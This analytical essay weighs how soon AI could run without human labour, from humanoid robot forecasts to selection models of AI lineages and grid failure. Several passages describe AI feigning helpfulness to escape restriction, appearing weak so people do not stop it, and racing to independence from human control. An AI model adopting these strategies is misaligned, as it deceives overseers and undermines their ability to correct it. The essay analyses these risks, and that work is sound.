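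In Denain and Rivière's scenario, demand for humanoids surges at the end of 2027, when output is already doubling every nine months, or growing about 2.5-fold a year. A wartime acceleration would raise that to between 3.5-fold and 5.5-fold a year. Three years of such growth would take output from 200,000 humanoids a year to between about 9 and 34 million, close to their figure of 10 to 30 million.

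Physical limits slow the growth of production. A new factory takes 6 to 9 months to build in China if money is not a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, although an American car plant can be converted in 6 to 10 months. Building capacity would therefore take up much of 2028.

The components in shortest supply are precision reducers, the gears in a robot's joints. The world makes about 3 million planetary reducers a year, which carry the load in joints such as the thighs. A fairly basic humanoid needs six, so the whole supply would be enough for 500,000 humanoids, with none left for other uses. Supply of another type, common in elbows, sets the same limit. Cameras, batteries and bearings are far from running short. Dexterous hands would make the shortage worse. Tesla's current design has about 50 actuators in each hand, and robots like that could need three times as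 many reducers or more. But reducers are much easier to make than chips and don't need a clean room, and Chinese firms are already expanding production.

Even with these limits, Denain and Rivière consider 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year clearly achievable by the end of 2030, while anything above 15 million would need unusual luck. They assume that robots able to do most manual work exist when the shock arrives, and they don't count the help robots could give in building more robots after the first waves of production. Without any shock, growth could be much slower. The market research firm IDC (2026) forecast in April that yearly shipments would pass 510,000 by 2030.

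The Epoch figures are hard to reconcile with Lee's longer forecasts, because manufacturing alone can't account for a 50-year wait. If output stood at 3 million a year at the end of 2030 and then doubled every year, factories would have made 100 million more humanoids by about the end of 2035. If output started at 1.5 million a year and doubled every two years, they would reach that total around 2040. Those dates are 8 to 12 years after the shock, near the fast end of the 10 to 20 years Lee allows for going from a prototype to a workforce.

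Physical work could need people for longer if robots wear out quickly. Factories that make 3 million robots a year can keep 30 million working if each lasts ten years, but only 6 million if each lasts two.

### Robots in paid work in 2026

Humanoid robot production has roughly kept its pace. Counterpoint Research (2026) counted more than 22,000 shipped worldwide in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the whole year, about three times the 2025 figure. Yicai's *机构：2026年第三季度全球人形机器人出货量超1.6万台* (2026) reports that the same firm counted more than 16,000 in the third quarter.

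Other counts of humanoid robot shipments differ widely. TechRepublic's *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge 272% as Chinese Vendors Capture 97% Share* (2026) gives about 19,100 for the first half of the year. *China's H1 humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 units* (Tao and Zhang, 2026) describes a Chinese industry report that counts more than 40,000 from China alone. All of the counts show a market growing very fast from a small base.

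Few of these robots work in factories or warehouses. Counterpoint Research found that over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half went to entertainment, research and the production of training data. Another 19% greeted or guided customers. Manufacturing took 13% and warehouses 5%, or about 4,000 robots together. Yicai reports that most of the third quarter's growth came from robots serving people in amusement parks, shops and other public places.

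Company accounts confirm that people are buying robots. Unitree's revenue rose 56% to 1.8 billion yuan in the first nine months of 2026, with a profit of 387 million yuan, according to a financial report cited in Global Times' *Humanoid robot firms including AgiBot report rapid revenue growth* (2026). But the accounts count sales to amusement parks the same as sales to factories, so they don't show how useful the robots are.

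Reports from factories are more informative, though nearly all the numbers come from the companies involved. In a trial in Siemens' logistics operations, a wheeled humanoid called HMND 01 moved 60 containers an hour with a success rate above 90%. Siemens' *Robotics & Embodied AI* says the trial, in Erlangen, Germany, lasted two weeks and the robot ran by itself for more than 30 minutes at a stretch. Xiaomi had two humanoids fit nuts on its car assembly line for three hours, and New Market Pitch's *Humanoid Real-Work Evidence Tracker* records a success rate of 90.2%, with one nut every 76 seconds. AgiBot, the largest humanoid maker, reports much better results from a tablet computer factory in Nanchang, China, where its G2 robot loads tablets into testing machines and sorts out the defective ones. IIoT World (2026) gives a rate of 310 tablets an hour, a success rate above 99.9%, and a continuous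 run of more than 140 hours.

A success rate means little until one knows how often the robot tries, so it helps to convert these figures into the time between failures:

| Robot and task | Reported success | Average time between failures |
|---|---|---|
| Siemens trial, moving containers | above 90% | at least 10 minutes |
| Xiaomi, fitting nuts | 90.2% | 13 minutes |
| AgiBot, loading tablets | above 99.9% | at least 3 hours |

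A robot may recover from some failures by itself, so it may need help less often than it fails. But a robot that fails every 10 minutes needs somebody close by. If robots fail every three hours and each failure takes a person five minutes to fix, one attendant could look after more than 30 of them. The factory would employ very few people but would still need them, as Lee predicts.

The AgiBot job is also about as orderly as factory work gets, with identical tablets going into identical slots. *A Factory-Floor Deployment Case Study of VLA Pipelines for Industrial Packaging Task* (Zhu, Schmitt and colleagues, 2026) describes a deployment at Siemens that involved floppy objects. A two-armed robot had to take a transparent bag holding a manual and a cable from a pile, tuck it into a carton beside the product, and leave it flat enough for the lid to close. The team started from a general robot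 model made by Physical Intelligence, recorded 2,535 demonstrations (about 10 hours), and installed special lighting and fixtures. They also had to simplify the job because the model had no memory and couldn't learn a repeated motion, such as the shaking a person does to settle the bag's contents.

The final success rates "did not meet expectations". In the two hardest trials, of 30 bags each, the percentages for each kind of mistake match 13 failures per trial, so the robot probably succeeded a little more than half the time. It left some of the contents on top of the product in 65% of the failures and picked up more than one bag in 23%. Zhu and colleagues traced a large share of the failures to cameras with a poor view, a problem that better camera placement might fix without any sense of touch.

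Humanoid robots still have little work experience. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that Agility's Digit robots have operated for more than 65,000 hours at customers' sites, about what 31 full-time employees work in a year. By comparison, around 5 million conventional industrial robots are in use (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026, *What “Safe Robot” Means*).

Robots' versatility is improving faster than their reliability. In May, a reporter for Understanding AI watched a robot made by the Chinese company Galbot take 40 seconds to put each box from a pharmacy warehouse into a chute. Galbot had to train the robot on every new product, but this took only five minutes. Google DeepMind (2026) reported in July that one of its models could adapt to a completely new robot body with a few hours of data. In August, a startup called Generalist announced a model that could learn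 a new task from one human demonstration, and another startup, Skild AI, soon said its model could do the same for tasks lasting up to ten minutes. If such results hold up in factories, they will undercut Lee's expectation that robots will stay specialised, because setting up a robot for an obscure job will no longer cost more than the job is worth.

### What would favour Lee, and what would favour Cotra

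Lee said a rapid rise in the number of humanoid robots, even mediocre ones, would change his mind. The number has tripled this year, but he meant robots that take over a growing share of human work, so robots that dance in theme parks don't count. If factories and warehouses bought hundreds of thousands of humanoids and then ordered more, that would be strong evidence against his view. He would also want to see repair costs fall.

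Cotra wants one graph of how good robotic hands are and another of the number of humanoid robots that factories make. She would also look for robots of any kind doing more of the work of producing chips and power. If that didn't happen, she would conclude that things were going more slowly than she had thought.

Cotra and Lee could both claim to be right in one quite likely future, where smart robot arms fixed to factory floors spread quickly but humanoids remain rare. Cotra could point to the growing share of production that was automated, and Lee to the people still doing physical work. The way to tell who was right would be to count the people left at each site and see whether the number ever reached zero. If a plant like the one in Nanchang went from needing human help every few hours to every few months, and robots handled the breakdowns, Cotra's ten years would look reasonable. If a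 plant still needed one attendant for every 30 robots year after year, it would be following Waymo's path.

Testing new software on unchanged robot hardware could show sooner whether the software or the hardware is the limit. If later versions of Astra learn to fit the puzzle piece using cameras alone, both Brooks's argument and Lee's worry about hands will be much weaker. If they master everything except tasks that depend on contact, the companies will have to build better hands, which will probably take years.

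In September 2025 Holson published 15 harder tasks that an eight-year-old could mostly do, such as opening doors and making a peanut butter sandwich. Within three and a half months, Physical Intelligence had done 10 of them with a robot it trained on each one separately. The robot succeeded only 52% of the time and took 4 to 10 times as long as a person on nearly all of them. In January 2026 Holson published a new list, which includes making a bed, hammering a nail and catching an egg without breaking it. As far as Understanding AI could tell, nobody had announced a solution to any of these by September.

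## Whether needing people gives AI a reason to treat them well

AI will probably keep needing people for ten years or less if Cotra is right, and for about fifty if Lee is. Butler guessed that machines would treat people kindly as long as they needed them. In November 2026, Lo and Zhao, of a financial engineering laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, modelled his guess mathematically. They found that dependence can favour AI that helps people, but only if people give more help to the AI systems that help them than to those that don't.

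Depending on people isn't enough to give an AI system a reason to treat them well. Suppose one system runs a free clinic that keeps electricians healthy, and the electricians repair the power lines it shares with a rival. The rival spends everything on making more copies of itself. It gets the same electricity without paying for a clinic, so it can make more copies and spread faster, even though both systems depend completely on people.

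### Lineages, failures and repairs

Natural selection can act on anything that multiplies, if the copies differ and pass on their differences. Lo and Zhao apply this idea to AI lineages. A lineage is a group of AI copies that inherit the same way of behaving, such as a family of models that a company trains by one recipe. A generation is one cycle of training and use, lasting three months to a year.

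In each generation, a copy is either aligned or self-directed. An aligned copy provides a service to people, which uses some of the resources it could have spent on multiplying. A self-directed copy spends all its resources on multiplying. These terms describe only what a copy does, so a copy of either kind need not care about people or want anything.

The copies in a lineage share software and often equipment, so one flaw or power cut can stop all of them at once. A stopped copy leaves descendants only if it is restored. People do some of the restoring and can choose which copies to help, though they sometimes misjudge which ones have helped them. The lineage may also be able to do some repairs itself.

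If people give help only after failures, a lineage's long-run growth rate per generation is:

growth = *p* × log[*A* + *H*(1 − *s*) + *fH*(2*s* − 1)] + (1 − *p*) × log[*m*(1 − *cf*)]

- *f* is the share of the lineage's copies that are aligned.
- *p* is the chance of a shared failure in any one generation.
- *s* is how accurately people direct their help. An aligned copy gets help with probability *s* and a self-directed copy with probability 1 − *s*, so 0.5 means that people help at random and 1 means that they never make a mistake.
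- *H* is the number of copies that survive a failure for each copy that people help.
- *A* is the number that survive, per copy, through the lineage's own repairs.
- *m* is the number of copies that a self-directed copy turns into in a normal generation.
- *c* is the fraction of that number that an aligned copy gives up.

The equation averages logarithms because populations multiply from one generation to the next. A lineage that falls to zero once cannot make up for it with good years, and the average reflects this because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

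One of Lo and Zhao's simulations has convenient numbers. A shared failure happens in one generation in 20 (*p* = 0.05), a self-directed copy normally becomes two (*m* = 2), and helping people costs a tenth of that (*c* = 0.1). People never help the wrong copy (*s* = 1), each copy they help survives as one copy (*H* = 1), and the lineage can't repair itself (*A* = 0). In 20 generations with exactly one failure, each original copy would leave:

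| Share of copies that are aligned | After 19 normal generations | After the failure as well |
|---|---|---|
| None | 524,000 | 0 |
| 10% | 433,000 | 43,000 |
| 50% | 198,000 | 99,000 |
| 100% | 71,000 | 71,000 |

The lineage that never helps people is by far the largest until the failure wipes it out. The lineage that always helps loses no copies but has grown slowly. The half-aligned lineage loses half its copies and still ends up 40% larger than the one that always helps. Alignment slows growth a little, but it is worth having when a failure happens because it limits the losses.

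Half is the best possible share with these numbers. When Lo and Zhao ran six lineages against each other for 200 generations, the wholly self-directed one disappeared at the first failure and the half-aligned one eventually became the most common. In general, as long as people do better than chance, the share that selection favours is:

best *f* = *p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s* + *A*/*H*) / (2*s* − 1)

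Results below 0 count as 0, and those above 1 count as 1. The first part, *p*/*c*, is the value of the insurance. The rest is protection that the lineage gets without giving anything up for it, because people help the wrong copies or because it can repair itself.

### How accurate people must be, and how much self-repair is too much

Selection favours some help for people only if people's accuracy *s* is above this threshold:

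*s* > [(1 − *p*)*c*(1 + *A*/*H*) + *p*] / [(1 − *p*)*c* + 2*p*]

The same condition can be written as a limit on self-repair compared with human help:

*A*/*H* < (2*s* − 1)*p* / [(1 − *p*)*c*] − (1 − *s*)

If helping people costs a tenth of normal growth, the formulas give these values:

| Chance of a shared failure per generation | Accuracy people must exceed if AI can't repair itself | Self-repair, as a share of human help, that ends the incentive even if people are perfectly accurate |
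|---|---|---|
| 5% | 74% | 53% |
| 2% | 86% | 20% |
| 1% | 92% | 10% |

AI can therefore lose its incentive to help people long before it can do without them. In the middle row, people are still five times as good at restoring AI as AI is, but selection already favours AI that gives them nothing.

The table also implies that the incentive weakens as engineers make AI systems more reliable. Rarer failures mean a lower *p*, which makes the insurance less valuable.

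Rewarding AI in normal times works much better. Suppose people also give extra money or hardware, worth a fraction *R* of normal growth, to copies they judge to be aligned. If (2*s* − 1)*R* is at least *c*, selection favours full alignment, however rare failures are and however well AI can repair itself. For example, if people judge alignment with 90% accuracy and alignment reduces growth by 10%, a reward of 12.5% is enough. This is probably the more realistic way for people to use AI's dependence, because AI needs electricity and chips every day but repairs only occasionally. It still works only if people can give AI something that helps it multiply.

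### How the incentive wears away

A lineage can put resources into self-repair instead of helping people, and Lo and Zhao compare how much protection each provides. In one of their examples, people are 95% accurate and each unit of growth given up to help them yields nine units of restoration. Selection favours helping people and no self-repair when self-repair yields eight units, but switches entirely to self-repair when it yields ten. The lineage still gives up between 4% and 5% of its growth for protection, but none of that goes to people. Because the change is abrupt, a long record of helpful behaviour would give little warning of it.

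The incentive can also disappear without any new technology if there are too many AI copies for people to look after. Take the numbers in the top row of the table, and suppose that people are perfectly accurate and self-repair is 5% as effective as human help. If the AI population then grows elevenfold while the number of repair crews stays the same, each copy gets an eleventh as much human help. Self-repair is then worth 55% as much as the human help each copy gets, which is over the limit. The incentive never returns if AI can keep multiplying without people, but if it can't, failures will sometimes cut the population enough to bring the incentive back.

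This applies to repairs that take up somebody's time, such as replacing a transformer. A software patch can restore a million copies as easily as one, and elsewhere in the paper Lo and Zhao assume that all human help works this way.

People may also stop making the effort to work out which AI systems deserve help, because everyone benefits when this is done well, including those who leave it to others. Lo and Zhao imagine two inherited types of human, one that checks before helping and one that helps at random. If both benefit equally, the careful type has slightly fewer descendants because checking takes effort, and it eventually dies out. If careful people keep some of the benefit for themselves, their habit can spread, but only once enough people share it to affect how AI behaves.

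This is the least convincing part of the model. Taxes pay for food inspectors, and we don't expect food safety to fail because inspectors have too few children. Lo and Zhao acknowledge that institutions could change the result. But the underlying problem is real, because a customer who buys from a cheaper and less helpful AI system saves money today while everybody shares the harm, and a country that inspects AI carefully may lose business to one that doesn't.

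### How much help is enough

AI could help people a little and still do them more harm than good. Lo and Zhao describe this with a simple equation for the human population:

human growth = *g* + *E* × [*fb* − (1 − *f*)*d*]

Here *g* is how fast the population would grow without AI, *b* is the benefit from aligned activity and *d* is the harm from self-directed activity. *E* is people's exposure to AI, which rises with the number of AI copies per person. If exposure can rise without limit, the aligned share *f* must be above *d*/(*b* + *d*) for people to continue to do well. When *b* and *d* are equal, more than half of AI activity must be aligned.

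Selection does not tend to produce the share of aligned AI activity that people need to survive. If failures happen in one generation in 50 and helping people slows AI's growth by a tenth, human help after failures can support an aligned share of at most 20%. That is enough only if each unit of aligned activity does more than four times as much good as a unit of self-directed activity does harm. Otherwise, if AI can multiply without human help faster than people do, the human population eventually falls towards zero, even though AI may still do some useful things for people.

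Lo and Zhao tried 400,000 combinations of values, all with AI unable to repair itself and no rewards in normal times. Selection favoured some alignment in 7.9% of them and enough alignment in 2.4%. Adding a reward worth 20% of normal growth raised the second figure to 36.4%. These percentages are weak evidence of humanity's actual chances, because Lo and Zhao chose the ranges for illustration. For instance, there is no record of shared failures from which to estimate *p*.

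Luck can matter too. In another set of 1,000 simulations, in which AI could repair itself and a larger human population could give more help, people came out ahead within ten human generations in 52% of runs. The paper shows one run that went well for people and one that went badly. In the run that went well, five shared failures in the first human generation held AI back while the human population grew. The other run had only one shared failure.

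Under Lo and Zhao's assumptions, AI that cannot restore itself at all cannot drive the human population to zero, even if it is mostly self-directed. As the human population shrinks, people can restore fewer copies, so each failure reduces the AI population more. Fewer copies do less harm, and the human population recovers. Heninger's argument that killing everyone would be suicide for AI applies only to AI that can foresee the danger, but this mechanism does not require foresight.

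The guarantee is weaker than it sounds because Lo and Zhao prove only that human numbers will not dwindle away permanently, not how low they might fall before recovering. In the equations, a population can shrink to a millionth of a person and then grow back, but a real population that falls to one person will die out. Lo and Zhao also assume that AI's influence on human population growth has an upper limit.

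The model also measures how many people there are, not how well they live. There are billions of chickens, but their numbers don't make their lives good. Human labour directed by AI could keep the population growing while leaving people powerless, and this would still count as a success under the model's equation.

### Whether AI evolves this way

At present people decide which AI systems to build and copy. Boudry and Friederich, in *The Selfish Machine?*, argue that this makes AI more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. People designed GPT-5 to succeed GPT-4, whereas wild animals compete and leave slightly different offspring. AI developers also borrow improvements from one another, which blurs the boundaries between lineages. Selection by people can favour obedience, as it has in many breeds of dog, or aggression, if an army is selecting.

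Boudry and Friederich agree that the danger would be grave if AI "went feral", meaning that it copied itself without human supervision and competed for computers and money. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), Boudry called Darwinian selection a proven way of producing selfish and aggressive creatures, whether they are software or living things. On this view, Lo and Zhao's main results describe a halfway state, in which AI multiplies by itself but people still do the repairs. Nobody has shown that any AI lineage is in that state now.

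Lo and Zhao do consider what happens while people are in control. People can restrict the copying of AI systems that they judge to be self-directed, but they make mistakes, and some systems may only pretend to be helpful. In one example, people misjudge a tenth of copies, real help reduces a copy's growth by 10%, and a convincing pretence reduces it by 15%. Honestly helpful copies grow fastest only if the penalty for self-direction is between about 12% and 56% of growth. A lighter penalty reduces growth too little to make helping worthwhile. A heavier one slows misjudged honest copies so much that pretenders outgrow honest copies overall.

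Selection is also slow. Lo and Zhao simulated three cases in which human control ended and the AI population then moved towards the share that selection favours. Getting close to that share typically took between 600 and 2,200 AI generations, depending on the case. At one generation every three months, 600 generations take 150 years, and AI would have stopped needing people by then according to both Cotra's median forecast and Lee's. Faster training cycles would shorten this, and large differences between lineages could matter much sooner, for example if a failure wipes out a lineage that nobody will restore.

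The insurance argument also assumes that copies in a lineage act independently, so that some help people while others don't, but copies of the same model may well all do the same thing. Lo and Zhao show that a lineage then does best by always helping or never helping, and that less self-repair is enough to end the incentive to help. With failures in one generation in 20, a cost of a tenth and perfectly accurate people, the incentive ends when self-repair reaches about 16% of human help, rather than 53%.

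The model's most important omission is planning. A lineage under selection adopts self-repair only once it takes fewer resources than relying on people for repairs. An AI that could plan might develop self-repair years earlier because it could foresee the value of independence. In the meantime, it might also help people generously to earn their trust or to stop them from interfering.

### Cooperation or a race to independence

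Two parties that need each other can both gain from trade, but each may fear what the other will do when that need ends. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that under present law, people and advanced AI systems would probably be in a prisoner's dilemma. Whatever the other side did, each would do better to disempower it permanently, although both would be better off at peace. They propose giving AI systems the right to own property, make contracts and sue. AIs could then profit from many small trades with people, and would have something to lose by attacking them.

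The proposal works only while there is something to trade. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, calculates when this holds for an AI that doesn't care about people and has nothing to fear from them. If the AI could produce 80% as much without people as with them, it would give up at most 20% of the available resources to keep them working. If people need 10% to be as well off as they were before AI, a fair deal is possible. Once the AI can produce 95% as much without them, it will offer at most 5%, which is less than they need. In this model, the AI's other capabilities don't affect the result.

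People might not get a good deal even while one is possible. An AI with much greater bargaining power would pay only enough to keep the work going. Mohseni also shows that suppliers who can replace one another bid the price down until each is no better off than if bargaining had failed. The AI would need electricians as a group, but each one would have little bargaining power unless they all negotiated together. The only firm able to make an essential chip would be in a much stronger position, but might use it to benefit only its owners.

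The harder problem is whether people could trust AI to keep its promises once it no longer needed them. People can still slow the building of robots and automated factories, and they might agree to go ahead if AI guaranteed them a share of the proceeds. But Mohseni concludes that people who expect to end up worse off will stop the transition, even when both sides could have gained from continuing it. If people stop every AI that looks capable enough to become independent, a capable AI also has a reason to look weak, whether or not it intends harm.

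Simon Goldstein's *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* also warns that rapid increases in AI's power would make bargains hard to trust, and that people have no reliable way to measure what AI can do. AI's dependence on people could therefore make conflict more likely for a time, because AI would have a reason to end that dependence quickly and people would have a reason to act before it did.

Describing the two sides as racing may give people too much credit. Cotra expects companies to automate the AI production stack for profit, which would end AI's dependence on people without AI doing anything underhand. People are also becoming more dependent on AI, and those who can't manage without it will find it hard to threaten to switch it off. Lo and Zhao estimate that, after selection among people, the share of their activity that stays independent of AI equals the chance that AI fails in a human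 generation divided by the fraction of human growth lost by staying independent. If AI fails in 6% of generations and independence reduces human growth by 30%, only a fifth of people's activity stays independent.

In a 2024 essay that Mohseni discusses, Matthew Barnett takes the more hopeful view that an AI that doesn't need people also has less reason to harm them. Mohseni agrees, provided that the AI can get what it wants without taking anything people have. An AI with modest goals might leave people alone, but one that could always use more land and electricity would compete with people for both, and could outbid them without being hostile to them. Farmers weren't hostile to horses either, but the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half after tractors and motor vehicles replaced them.

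## What it takes to keep AI running without people

Cotra's test for self-sufficient AI, taken literally, is whether it would keep running if everyone on Earth vanished tonight and left every machine switched on. Today's AI would certainly fail. Losing some workers would stop it within a day, but losing others would make no difference for years.

### The first night

Electricity would probably fail first. A grid stores very little energy, so power stations have to match demand almost exactly from second to second. Automatic controls can correct small mismatches, but operators have to step in when the mismatch is large. *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?* (Crump, 2022) describes the Texas winter storm of February 2021, when power stations could not meet demand and operators had to disconnect customers.

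The most detailed estimate of how long the power would last is in *When the zombies take over how long till the electricity fails*, SDStaff Una's serious answer to a joke question that a reader sent to the website The Straight Dope. Una drew on months spent in power station control rooms and on conversations with nuclear operators and gas experts.

| Power station | Likely running time with nobody there | What would stop it |
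|---|---|---|
| Coal | 12 to 18 hours in many cases | Empty coal bunkers or an unanswered alarm |
| Gas, with a steam stage | 1 or 2 days | Faults in its more complicated controls |
| Gas, simple turbine | 1 to 3 days | Loss of pressure in the pipeline |
| Nuclear | A few days to a week | A condition that requires an operator's response |
| Hydroelectric | Days or weeks | Equipment failure |

Coal power stations are the hardest to run without people because bulldozers have to keep pushing coal onto a conveyor. The bunkers inside the station hold enough coal for about 8 to 24 hours, and the control room gets a critical alarm every one to three hours on average.

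The grid would fail well before its most durable power stations. When one station drops out, the voltage falls along nearby lines, and safety devices disconnect more equipment to protect it, which can start a chain reaction. In August 2003 this shut down more than 265 North American power stations within a few hours, even though people were working to stop it. They saved an "island" in western New York that kept supplying itself and later helped to restart the rest. SDStaff Una guessed that, with nobody to create such islands, blackouts would begin within 4 to 6 hours and most of the United States and Canada would be dark within 24. National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also estimates that fossil-fuel power stations would keep running for a day or less.

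These are informed guesses that nobody can test, and they are old. SDStaff Una describes a country that got half its electricity from coal, and coal's share has since fallen by more than half. More gas, wind, solar and batteries might help keep the grid running through the first night, but the gas pipelines would lose pressure within a few days, or sooner if their electrical equipment had no power.

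Both accounts also assume that the control rooms are empty, but in Cotra's test the AI is still there. If power companies had already given it access to the controls, it could respond to alarms, cut power to the cities, where nobody needs it any more, and run separate local grids around the data centres. Nuclear stations can go about 500 days between refuellings, and rain refills the reservoirs behind dams. I would guess an AI with good access could keep some data centres going for weeks or months. Coal would not help much, because although a typical station has 45 to 60 days' worth in its yard, the AI could not move it without self-driving bulldozers.

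When grid power fails, a data centre runs on batteries for a few minutes and then on diesel generators. National Geographic reports that backup generators at places such as hospitals have a 40% failure rate, and that most would last no more than a day or two with nobody to refill the tanks and check the oil. Data centre companies generally maintain their generators better and store more fuel, but that fuel would still run out if nobody refilled the tanks.

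### Heat and broken parts

A power cut normally stops the cooling, which matters little because the computers stop too. The danger is that the pumps or fans lose power while the computers still have it. In a hall with 1,000 cubic metres of air and computers drawing one megawatt, nearly all that power turns into heat, enough to warm the air by one degree Celsius every 1.2 seconds. The walls and equipment absorb much of it, so the hall would take minutes rather than seconds to overheat. The chips would then slow down and switch themselves off, usually without permanent damage. How long the cooling would last in an empty building is very uncertain, because it depends on how many spare pumps there are and whether any pipes leak.

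Faults in the computers themselves are very common. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026), in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, describe a job at Meta that trained a model on about 32,000 accelerators, the specialised chips that run AI. It suffered 2.3 interruptions a day for every 1,000 servers, and hardware caused 78% of them. They estimate that a job using 100,000 accelerators would fail every 18 minutes. (If each server holds eight accelerators and the rate per server stays the same, the answer would be about 50 minutes, so the larger job must be less reliable or the two counts must differ.)

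Most of these interruptions don't mean a chip has died. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) reports 17 failures in 55 days on a cluster of 504 newer accelerators in 63 servers. Judging by the error codes, eight needed a reset or a reboot and two needed only a restart of the program. The other seven included machines that were unreachable or had slowed down. When the cluster's software restarted jobs by itself, the median downtime was 1.9 hours, compared with 3.3 hours when people did it. The software succeeded in only 4 of 12 series of attempts, compared with one in eight for manual restarts.

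The share of failures that a restart fixes varies widely between reports. *Leto* (2026), a paper on recovering from such failures, cites one set of large training jobs at ByteDance in which restarting on the same hardware resolved 22.7% of failures, and a study of a smaller cluster in which restarting resolved 73%.

Finding the cause of a failure can be harder than fixing it. At Meta, 37 interruptions came from corrupted numbers in the calculations, not from visibly broken machines. Engineers traced them to seven servers in investigations that took between several hours and several days. AI could plausibly take over these investigations soon, since they consist mostly of running tests and reading the results, but someone would still have to remove the faulty server.

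*ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates of 2% to 5% a month at IBM, with many failures requiring repair by the manufacturer. If 2% of servers broke each month and nobody repaired them, 78% would still be working after a year. At 5% a month, 54% would be. Computing capacity would decline slowly if the AI only needed to run copies of a finished model, because each copy needs only its own few chips. Training would be more vulnerable, since one faulty server can halt an entire job.

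### How long the chips would last

If accelerators fail at random with a mean life of six years, the fraction still working after *t* years without replacements is e^(−*t*/6). Half are gone after 6 × ln 2, or about 4.2 years. Other assumptions give quite different answers:

| Assumption | Half gone after | Still working after 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Mean life of 2.8 years | 1.9 years | 3% |
| Mean life of 6 years | 4.2 years | 19% |
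| 9% of the remaining chips fail each year | 7.3 years | 39% |

Six years is a conventional estimate for the lifetime of computing hardware. AI Impacts gave a range of five to seven years, and *Measured from the feed* (2026), a study of AI video generation, assumes three to seven. The three-year figure comes from *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, which bases it on the record of Titan, an American supercomputer that ran from 2012 to 2019.

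Other readings of the Titan data are much more favourable. *SSH-Net* (2026) counts 4,220 first failures of the two main kinds among 19,319 chips, or 22%. Goedecke, in *AI GPUs probably live longer than three years*, found that more than 95% of the chips nearest the cold air supply survived three years. If failures were random and the mean life were 2.8 years, only about a third would have survived that long. The 2.8 years is probably the average age of the chips that failed, which leaves out all those that didn't. The 22% is also imperfect, because the operators replaced some chips before the machine retired, and nobody knows how long those would have lasted.

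The 9% comes from Shilov's *Datacenter GPU service life can be surprisingly short*, which scaled up 54 days of failures in an earlier Meta training job. It probably overstates how many chips died, because a restart would have fixed some of the failures. Shilov's headline claim, that the chips last one to three years, rests on a quotation from an unnamed Google architect. Goedecke traced the quotation to what looks like a paid interview that an anonymous investor had posted online. Goedecke also mentions that Google says it has eight-year-old AI chips in constant use, and that in February 2026 the head of Amazon's cloud business said it had never retired a server containing A100 chips, which Nvidia introduced in 2020.

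Newer chips may be less durable. *Leto* cites a study in which uncorrectable memory errors were 3.2 times as frequent on the H100 as on the older A100, possibly because the H100 has more memory. Chips also tend to fail faster as they age, which the random-failure formula leaves out. But even in the table's worst case, half the chips still work after nearly two years, whereas the grid might fail on the first night. Chip wear therefore becomes a problem only for an AI that can already keep the power on and do its own repairs.

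### From the mine to the data centre

An AI that had solved those problems would eventually need new chips, which have a long supply chain. Globaia's *Machine Intelligence Infrastructure*, an atlas of the AI production stack, divides that supply chain into 109 stages in 15 countries. At 32 of these stages, a single company, country or site controls most of the world's supply. High-purity quartz comes from Spruce Pine, a small town in North Carolina, and an insulating film inside Nvidia's chips is made from Brazilian sugarcane.

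One missing input can stop AI from running. *Quantifying Systemic Vulnerability in the Foundation Model Industry* (Pirrone, Fricano and Fazio, 2025) compares AI to the space shuttle Challenger, which was lost because of one defective seal. AI needs both chips and electricity, and a surplus of one can't make up for a lack of the other. The paper puts Taiwan's share of advanced chip-making capacity at 92%, and says that a new chip factory takes five years and more than $20 billion to build.

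To replace the people in this chain, machines would need five kinds of skill. Take a water pump. Something has to operate it, work out why it has stopped, repair it, build the pump house and, when the pump is beyond repair, make another one. Software is already good at operating things and is getting better at finding faults. The other three skills need bodies, and people use all five at nearly every stage:

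| Layer | What machines already do | What people still do | Hardest skill to replace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mines | Drive trucks and drill at some large sites | Set explosives, change tyres, free jammed crushers | Repair |
| Refineries and chemical plants | Keep temperatures, pressures and flows steady | Inspect pipes, clean tanks, overhaul equipment | Repair |
| Makers of chip-making machines | Cut and measure components | Assemble, align and service each machine | Making replacements |
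| Chip factories | Carry silicon wafers around and run each step | Trace defects, adjust and mend the machines | Fault diagnosis |
| Power stations and grids | Regulate output and disconnect faulty equipment | Overhaul turbines, mend lines, bring in fuel | Repair |
| Data centres | Detect faults, restart programs, move work elsewhere | Replace parts, fix leaks, put up new halls | Construction |

Most of the people needed to keep AI running work outside the data centres that run it. A large data centre might need a few dozen to a few hundred staff, although building it takes far more people. A nuclear power station typically employs several hundred. TSMC, the Taiwanese chip manufacturer, has more than 80,000 employees. ASML, the Dutch company that makes TSMC's most advanced machines, has more than 40,000, many of whom install and service machines at customers' factories. These totals exclude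 the contractors and parts suppliers that both companies rely on.

Lee suspects that chip factories have already automated most of their routine work. He told Cotra that they still need someone with very specific knowledge on the night shift because machines sometimes break. This suggests that the number of workers in a factory is a poor guide to how hard it would be to run without them, since machines could replace nine-tenths of the staff and leave the factory just as dependent on the rest.

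The companies that make chipmaking machines may be the hardest to automate. ASML's most advanced scanners print circuits with light made by a laser that vaporises 50,000 droplets of molten tin a second. The company sells only a few dozen of these scanners a year. A robot that fits the same part a million times soon pays for itself, but there is little reason to automate a job that comes up 50 times a year and changes with each new model. Cotra's general-purpose robots would solve this if they could learn such a job as easily as a new employee does.

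The supply chain could be missing some stages on the day people vanished, as long as machines could restore each one before stocks ran out. A data centre can run without a working quartz mine for as long as its chips last, and a chip factory can use up the wafers in its storeroom. Machines would have hours to restore electricity, but probably years to restore chip production.

In *The Path to Self-Sustaining AI* (2024), the Japanese AI researcher Hiroshi Yamakawa tried to estimate how difficult it would be for AI to keep running without people. He listed 21 technologies that AI would need, from self-repair to finding raw materials, and asked several language models to rate each one. He concluded that complete independence could take more than a century at current levels of technology, though human help could greatly shorten that. I give this estimate very little weight because the ratings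 came from 2024 language models, which had also helped draw up the list and had no special knowledge of how long it takes to automate a factory.

### What the manuals leave out

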